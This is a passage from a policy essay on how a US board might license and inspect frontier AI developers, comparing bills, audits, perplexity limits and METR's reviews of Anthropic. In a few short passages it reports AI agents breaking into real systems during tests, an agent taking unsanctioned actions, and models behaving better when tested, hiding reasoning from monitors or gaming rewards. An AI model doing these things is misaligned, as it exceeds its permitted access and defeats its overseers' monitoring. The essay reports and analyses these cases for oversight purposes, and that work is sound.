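| European Union | No license; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | AI Office | The Commission, then the Court of Justice | Legislature, with details from the Commission |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, before public release | The same agency and provincial offices | The same agency can suspend a service | The same agency, with other ministries |
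| Great American AI Act draft | No license or emergency power; attorneys general can seek injunctions | Private verifiers licensed by a federal center | Courts | Congress; the center's standards are voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, in emergencies | Private verifiers licensed by an under secretary | The Secretary, then courts; courts impose penalties | The under secretary |
| FINRA-style watchdog | Not settled | Industry-backed body | Not settled | Industry-backed body, under federal oversight |
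| ARI blueprint | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | The government decides on compliance; courts decide on longer halts | Federal regulator |
| Cantwell framework | Audit required before release; who could block is not settled | Government and independent experts | Not settled | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
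| Anthropic draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Evaluators registered with the department | A judge | Commerce registers evaluators; wider powers unclear |

Blumenthal and Hawley's body is the closest of the American proposals to a combined-powers board, since it alone would license developers. ARI's regulator would come fairly close if Congress gave all its functions to one agency, which ARI allows but does not require. That agency would inspect companies, judge whether they complied, and set binding standards, but companies would not need its permission to train or release a model. The FRONTIER Act puts most of the government's powers in one department but gives routine inspections to private firms. Anthropic's draft divides the powers most sharply, because the department that suspects a danger could not itself stop the model.

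### Stopping a dangerous model

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to file a statement each year and pay a fee to develop, release or run a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the government has no stated power to reject it on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

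The power to block a model comes later, when the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. The Secretary could act against models that a company has released, uses only internally or is still training.

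Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. Unless the danger is too urgent, the company will have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by April 10, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which lasts up to 90 days. To renew the final order, the Secretary must find that the danger still exists.

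Before a final order, the company could go to court only with a constitutional claim. It could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, but the attorney general would have to sue for the money.

The Secretary would both issue the order and decide whether it was justified. The Secretary could appoint someone else to run the hearing, but the bill doesn't require that person to be separate from the staff who built the case. The 1946 law on separation of functions probably wouldn't require this either, because it applies to formal hearings and the bill doesn't clearly require one.

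The FRONTIER Act would also bar the rest of the government, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to June's export controls, although officials might still impose export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival.

Anthropic, whose models had been subject to those controls, has drafted a bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. CNA reports that the draft uses similar thresholds for deaths and damage and bars other agencies from suspending a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

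ARI would let named senior officials act first but bring in a judge sooner. Their order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also wants companies to write into their safety plans the conditions under which they would stop. If a company and the regulator disagreed over whether a safeguard was good enough, work on the model would halt until they settled it. Doubt would therefore count against the company, much as it does in approval regulation, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government has to show that a model is dangerous.

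Cantwell's framework may come closest to requiring approval. It would require independent audits to confirm that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model. If a failed audit legally barred the release, the audit would work much like a license. She has not specified who would make that decision or where a company could appeal.

### Licensing the inspectors instead of the companies

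The 2023 proposals would have licensed AI companies. The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would instead license private firms, called independent verification organizations, to inspect those companies.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it before or at release. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. Only a "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed verifier. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says that tying the rules to spending would spare startups needless red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte,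 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The annual auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, while the licensed verifier would also judge whether they are good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do about any weaknesses, and the verifier would then give its opinion on the plan. The verifier would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

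The bill sets the standard for "acceptable" safeguards by comparing a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk, weighing the size and likelihood of each. Drug regulators use a similar rule, approving a drug when its expected harm is smaller than its benefit. A verifier would have to make that judgment for technology whose worst accidents may not have happened yet.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that fixed government rules can't keep up with AI, while competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. The government could revoke a verifier's license if models it had assessed proved inadequately protected. A verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a good fix that the company ignored, which gives verifiers a reason to record the problems they find. But they would be immune from nearly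 all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty they faced.

The company would choose its own verifier, as steamboat captains chose inspectors under the 1838 Act, but only from licensed firms. The government would write the rules on conflicts of interest and could order an extra assessment at any time.

A company would have to respond to a verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't directly require it to carry them out. If a weakness the verifier found did not violate the company's own safety plan or a federal minimum, and did not threaten an imminent catastrophe, the government would have little power to make the company fix it. Fathom itself wants Congress to add ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

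Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do all the inspections at first, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Each company would have a standing team of examiners, like the ones the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. If enough good private firms appeared, each company would pick one to examine it alongside the government. Later, the government would also assign each company a second firm. The government would always do some of the inspections itself, and would never let a private firm decide whether a company's safety plan met the federal standard. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, so that no company paid its verifier directly. ARI expects the government to have the competence to do inspections, but too few examiners for the volume of work.

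Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Cantwell wants both government and independent testers.

### Standards that could bind a company

Inspectors need standards to check developers against. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. The draft would also have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, permanent in law. CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, but its security standards would have been voluntary. Obernolte said he wanted a clear federal framework that promoted innovation and protected people from new risks.

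The FRONTIER Act has stronger rulemaking. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set binding minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, and would have to review them every year. The usual notice and comment procedure would apply.

The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. ARI would let its regulator adjust the same threshold as it became a poorer guide to what models could do, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

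*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the under secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above normal government salaries. The FRONTIER Act has neither provision, and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering companies. Blumenthal warned about this weakness in 2023, and Congress could fix it without reassigning any powers. The Secretary of Commerce would also appoint the under secretary without Senate approval, so the person writing the rules would have little protection from political pressure.

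ARI's regulator would draw on companies' published commitments, government analysis and outside research, but would make the final decision. It could change technical requirements as safety research improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. ARI argues that companies can now weaken their own commitments whenever they like, and that they know enough to advise on standards but should not write them. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Cantwell would have NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, write standards for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

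Federal rules could also replace state ones. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block a narrower set of state rules, but with no end date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. The sponsors wanted one national standard instead of different rules in different states. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that blocking state laws would be a "generational mistake", because states had acted when Congress had not. Under ARI's blueprint, a company could skip a state requirement only if an equally protective federal one covered the same conduct.

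### The FINRA model

FINRA, a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, holds versions of all four powers. Federal law effectively requires firms that sell securities to the public to join. FINRA registers brokers and tests their knowledge, examines firms' books, and writes rules, most of which need the SEC's approval. When its staff accuse a firm of breaking a rule, a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry normally decides the case. The panel can fine or expel the firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a court.

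Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. Independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay for staff and computing, and the federal government would oversee the body. The body would work with national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised the plan. The plan is attractive because an industry-funded body could probably pay enough to hire people who understand the newest models.

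Claims Journal reports that the plan Bessent helped develop is similar and would have the body report to the SEC. Technology companies wanted something more predictable than the administration's case-by-case demands, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both industries would help set the standards. In July the president's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and its designers had not decided how to fund the body, what tests it would run, or what the SEC would do.

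FINRA's compulsory membership and its reliance on a government agency to review its decisions would be hard to copy without Congress. If membership were voluntary, an AI developer that disliked the tests could leave. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that much power alone. An AI watchdog that wanted to block a release would probably face the same problem, and would need federal officials who could review its decision quickly.

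### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would block only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's office published a summary on November 19 but had not published the text of the revised bill a week later.

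Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The department could also order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants to pass the bill before the current Congress ends. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a gap in the bill, which covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others, whereas that breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

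Other proposals revive the idea of a dedicated agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 1047, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead model testing.

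None of these plans can easily become law. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Democrats have too few seats to override a veto from a president who has encouraged the industry to regulate itself. On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to include, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones.

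## Where the model fits frontier AI and where it breaks

Members of Congress disagree partly about how closely AI resembles a reactor or a drug. In some ways it is very similar. *Certified Safe* points out that only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and that these companies develop them in similar stages and know far more about them than the government or the public does. A model can also hurt people who never chose to use it, as a chlorine plant can.

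In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that FDA-style approval, applied simply, would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. Those harms may spread from one system to others, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it. Several companies may also share the work of building, adapting and running a system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule approval out, but thought governments would first need better tests and some experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

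### Training, internal use, release or the developer

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or give it more computing time for each answer. Any of these changes may add abilities that reviewers never tested.

Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that the government could license each stage separately. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith warns against regulating only the last stage, because a thief could steal a model from a poorly secured data center before anyone applied to release it.

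A board that licensed only releases would have had no say over several recent Anthropic models while the company was using them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June. In December Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

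A training license would reach them earlier, but officials would have to decide which projects need one before anybody knew what the models could do. Most proposals base that decision on the amount of computation used in training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶, which officials could not lower, was therefore already too high for many of the models it was meant to cover.

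Licensing the developer avoids much of this trouble. The license could set conditions on security, testing and the internal use of new models, much as an airline's certificate covers how it trains crews and maintains aircraft. The board could decide which developers need a license by their spending on AI as well as by the size of one training run. This would still miss a small company that found a much cheaper method, so the board would also need the power to require a license because of what a developer's models can do.

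### Open weights and foreign developers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run or modify the model. A board could refuse permission before release, but afterward it could not recall the copies or inspect everyone who had one. Suspension and revocation, which let other regulators correct a mistaken approval, would therefore be nearly useless. That is a good reason to test open models more strictly, including for what they can do after a hostile user removes the safeguards. Stricter tests would, however, also burden researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

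Foreign developers are harder still to regulate. The FDA can influence foreign drug makers because they want American customers and customs officers can stop their shipments. A foreign developer that gives its weights away has less to lose. A board could bar American cloud companies from hosting the model, but individuals could still download it.

A delay at home might also help rivals abroad. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a rule delayed every new generation of American models by 90 days and Chinese developers lost no time, two to four delays would use up the lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, since companies can do other work while they wait, and developers who learn from American models would slow down too.

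In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough to allow some regulation of speed, and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that if no lead is ever large enough, the race with China becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. The race is still a serious objection to any rule that causes months of delay. It applies much less to inspections or incident reports, which need not delay anything.

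### No agreed measure of "safe enough"

The NRC and the FAA can express safety as the probability of a damaged core or a lost aircraft. These estimates are uncertain, but engineers broadly agree on what they are estimating. AI developers have no comparable number. *Certified Safe* identifies five main obstacles, two of which are writing a complete list of the requirements a model must meet before release and inventing reliable experiments to test whether it meets them.

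Testing alone cannot fill the gap. If the tests resemble real use, a model that fails seriously on 1 in 1,000 tasks still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure. At 10 million tasks a day, that model would fail seriously 10,000 times a day. Aircraft engineers face the same problem and get around it by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would make even a million clean tests less reassuring.

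Regulators have worked without a settled numerical standard before. The FDA judges each drug's benefits against its risks. The steamboat board had little scientific basis for its pressure tests, though its inspectors could see whether a boiler burst.

### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a number that companies could at least measure. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its loss is

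*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. Researchers usually quote the loss, also called log-perplexity.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores, measured on its own private code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the second model gave it 47%. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. Small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score.

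Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. On November 30 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted companies to show that they could monitor their models before passing the first limit. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A board would set the milestone, decide how to measure it and do the verification.

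Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, which can make the model far more capable without changing the loss. Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a general index of capability. The figures are in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

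| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the number, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score instead of doing the task.

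Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a constant perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

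Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the private test data. A public body could keep one secret test set for all companies, which would also make cheating harder.

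Perplexity is more like a reactor's power output than its chance of an accident. The AEC had good reason to examine reactors more closely when they were several times larger than any that had run before, but a reactor's size did not show whether its emergency cooling worked. A board could similarly use perplexity to decide which models need closer review, but it would be a poor test for approving them. The two companies disagree about this less than it first appears, since OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

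Monitoring has no settled measure either. Developers now watch for trouble partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Kaplan acknowledged that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning, when asked to, better than earlier models could. A board that made today's method its standard might have to replace it within a year or two.

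### What METR could see

Without a reliable number, a regulator has to judge a company's evidence, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently did with a report from Anthropic. In that report, published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

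The reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples the company withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Laws that rely mainly on published safety plans have the same weakness, however honest the company is.

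METR saw this material because Anthropic let it. For the October review, METR worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more private data. METR again found the risk of catastrophe low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic this time redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR, including its analysis of what might slow AI research down. There may be good commercial or security reasons for that, but a board could keep the same secrets from the public while its own officials read them.

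SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the industry, too small, and powerless if Anthropic changes its mind. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The October review was critical enough to suggest that METR can be candid despite these ties. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it cannot make Anthropic fix anything or let METR back in.

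### Pooled reports, public tests and examiners

A request from outside can uncover problems even before anyone reads the answer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during three tests. While assembling records for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious.

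One outside partner had built all four tests. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. A board entitled to receive incident reports promptly could have asked at once who else used that partner's tests. It could also have noticed that OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and then written a rule on how companies must isolate test systems.

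Pooling would add less for AI than it did for reactors in one respect, because there are only a handful of leading developers and each already sees an enormous number of its own models' mistakes. The gain would come from comparing companies' methods and learning about failures that a company would rather keep quiet. METR tried a version of this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies took part voluntarily, so a company with something embarrassing to hide could decline to join a future study.

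Government testers can use secrets that private testers cannot. Smith notes that the Energy Department controls information about nuclear weapons, which matters for testing whether a model would reveal any. Government testing also carries risks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent took unsanctioned actions during its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

Any inspector would struggle to find enough experts to review records on this scale. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that banks get much larger teams. Examiners could use AI to read the records, as Anthropic did, but they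 should probably not rely on the company's own model to find faults in related models.

Smith observed in 2024 that people who understand machine learning mostly work in companies and universities. Money need not stop a regulator from hiring them. Paying 200 specialists $1 million a year each would cost $200 million a year. That is 4% of $5 billion, the revenue above which the FRONTIER Act would treat a single developer as very large. Congress would have to exempt the board from normal government pay scales and let it charge fees. It would also have to decide how to handle staff who own shares in AI companies. A researcher with several million dollars in AI stock has a financial interest in the board's decisions, but may not take the job if it requires selling the stock.

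### Eighteen months, thirty days and the next model

The NRC aims to review a reactor in 18 months, and the reactor may then run for decades. AI companies replace their best models much sooner.

| Process or gap | Length |
|---|---|
| NRC's target for reviewing a new reactor | 18 months |
| From Anthropic's first Mythos-class models to general release | About 4 months |
| Wait that Amodei proposes before a new model helps build the next | 60–90 days |
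| Gaps between Anthropic's three unreleased models of August to November 2026 | 1–2 months |
| Longest early access under the voluntary federal framework | 30 days |
| Average gap between four Gemini 4 releases, mid-October to November 18, 2026 | About 11 days |

The last figure comes from dates that Freedom Bunker reports, and it exaggerates the pace, because models in one family may differ little. Even so, a company that built a new internal model every six weeks would finish about a dozen during one 18-month review. The model under review would be obsolete by the time it was approved, and the company would already have used its successors internally.

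A 30-day review fits the schedule better, but it is long enough only for tests that officials have already prepared. Nobody could have searched hundreds of millions of records or studied a new kind of failure in that time. AI is also speeding up its own development. thezvi reports that METR estimates capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, as much changes during a 90-day review as used to change during a 180-day one.

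A board could keep up only by starting its review before the model was finished. Examiners inside the company could watch training and prepare tests while it ran, and the company would then need permission only for the last step. The FAA does something similar by agreeing on requirements with a manufacturer years before the first flight. The board could also approve a family of models and review only the differences in each new member. But Boeing won approval of the 737 MAX as a change to an older aircraft, and reviewers who looked mainly at what was new still misjudged MCAS. The board would therefore need to retest the whole system from time to time.

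Amodei's outline for legislation, published on November 30, includes several of these ideas. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarizes it as mandatory risk assessments that cover internal use, independent tests with a power to block, examiners inside companies, the 60-to-90-day wait, and capability limits that regulators could enforce. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models to help with research on later ones, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can end a voluntary wait whenever it likes, which is the main argument for requiring one by law.

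### Incumbents and useful work

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace and notes that Amodei's company was ahead when he called for slowing down. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video startup, worries that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Stigler's theory of regulation predicts a similar outcome, and Thomas's study of drug companies found some evidence of it.

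The size of the effect would depend on where Congress sets the threshold. Exempting companies that spend little on AI would remove most of the burden on newcomers, but the exemption gets riskier as training becomes cheaper. A board could also reduce the burden by publishing its tests and paying for small applicants to take them. A limit on capability would help today's leaders in another way, because nobody could overtake them by much, and I see no simple fix for that.

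Delay also deprives the public of a model's benefits. Altman and Brockman point out that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping people defend computers against attack. If a model's benefits are worth $2 billion a month, a two-month review has to prevent at least $4 billion in expected harm to justify the delay. It could do so by providing a 4% chance of avoiding a $100 billion disaster, but as Carpenter and Ezell argue, nobody can estimate such probabilities well.

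Delaying a model's general release can itself have benefits. Amodei wrote that Anthropic offered its first Mythos-class models only to selected partners, who used them to fix weaknesses before attackers could buy similar tools. A board could do the same by letting hospitals, researchers or security teams use a model during its review.

### Free speech and a clear statute

American courts are far more suspicious of licenses for speech than of licenses for reactors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a censorship board's approval before anyone could show a film. It held that a censor must go to court quickly and prove that the law does not protect the film. Under approval regulation, by contrast, the applicant has to prove its case and cannot proceed until the regulator decides.

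The government could require a license to run an AI model without necessarily licensing speech. Computer code both expresses ideas and makes machines do things, and courts have differed on how far the government can restrict it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption code, but the court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did and not what it expressed. The Supreme Court has also allowed permit requirements that ignore the content of speech, such as those for large gatherings in a park, if officials follow clear standards and courts can review their decisions.

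A board's legal position would therefore be strongest when it regulated security at a data center or the internal use of a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Its position would be weaker if it stopped someone from publishing weights, and weakest if it refused a model because of the opinions in its answers, as Chinese officials can. But nobody can undo the publication of weights. For those cases Congress could copy the *Freedman* procedure and require the board to go to court within days, much as ARI proposes for all emergency orders.

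A board would also need explicit authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization before it claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. Licensing frontier AI would surely be such a question. The Commerce Department could probably defend an export control aimed at foreign nationals, but not a general licensing system under the same law. Vague statutory wording has also been riskier since *Loper Bright*, so Congress should at least specify which developers need a license, which harms the board may consider, and whether its power extends to training and internal use.

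### Existing agencies, insurers and private verifiers

Congress could avoid creating a board by giving the work to existing agencies, but Smith finds that none fits well. The Commerce Department has AI testers and runs export controls, but it also promotes American business, so it would have a dual mandate. The Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience keeping secrets. Its staff might be the quickest to start testing, though AI would compete with its other work. Agencies such as the FDA and FAA can judge AI in a medical device or a cockpit well, and a new board should probably leave those uses to them. But they see a model only when it is used in their field, and none could inspect the company that trained it.

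Liability backed by insurance needs fewer officials. It should work well for frequent, traceable harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and insurers would learn from claims against many companies. It works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion expects to pay $1 million a year, so its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is one-hundredth of the public's. The richest developers could pay much of the rest themselves, which would give them more reason to be careful. A small developer, or one whose published weights a stranger had modified, might pay almost nothing. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

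Private verifiers can hire faster than the government and pay better. METR's work is the best evidence for them, since its reviewers found weaknesses that the public could not have seen. It also shows that, without public authority, verifiers lack a right to enter, control over what they publish, and someone with power to act on their findings. A board could supply all three by assigning and paying the verifiers itself. Its own examiners would then have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, because the FAA's experience with Boeing shows that an agency may learn little from checks it no longer knows how to do.
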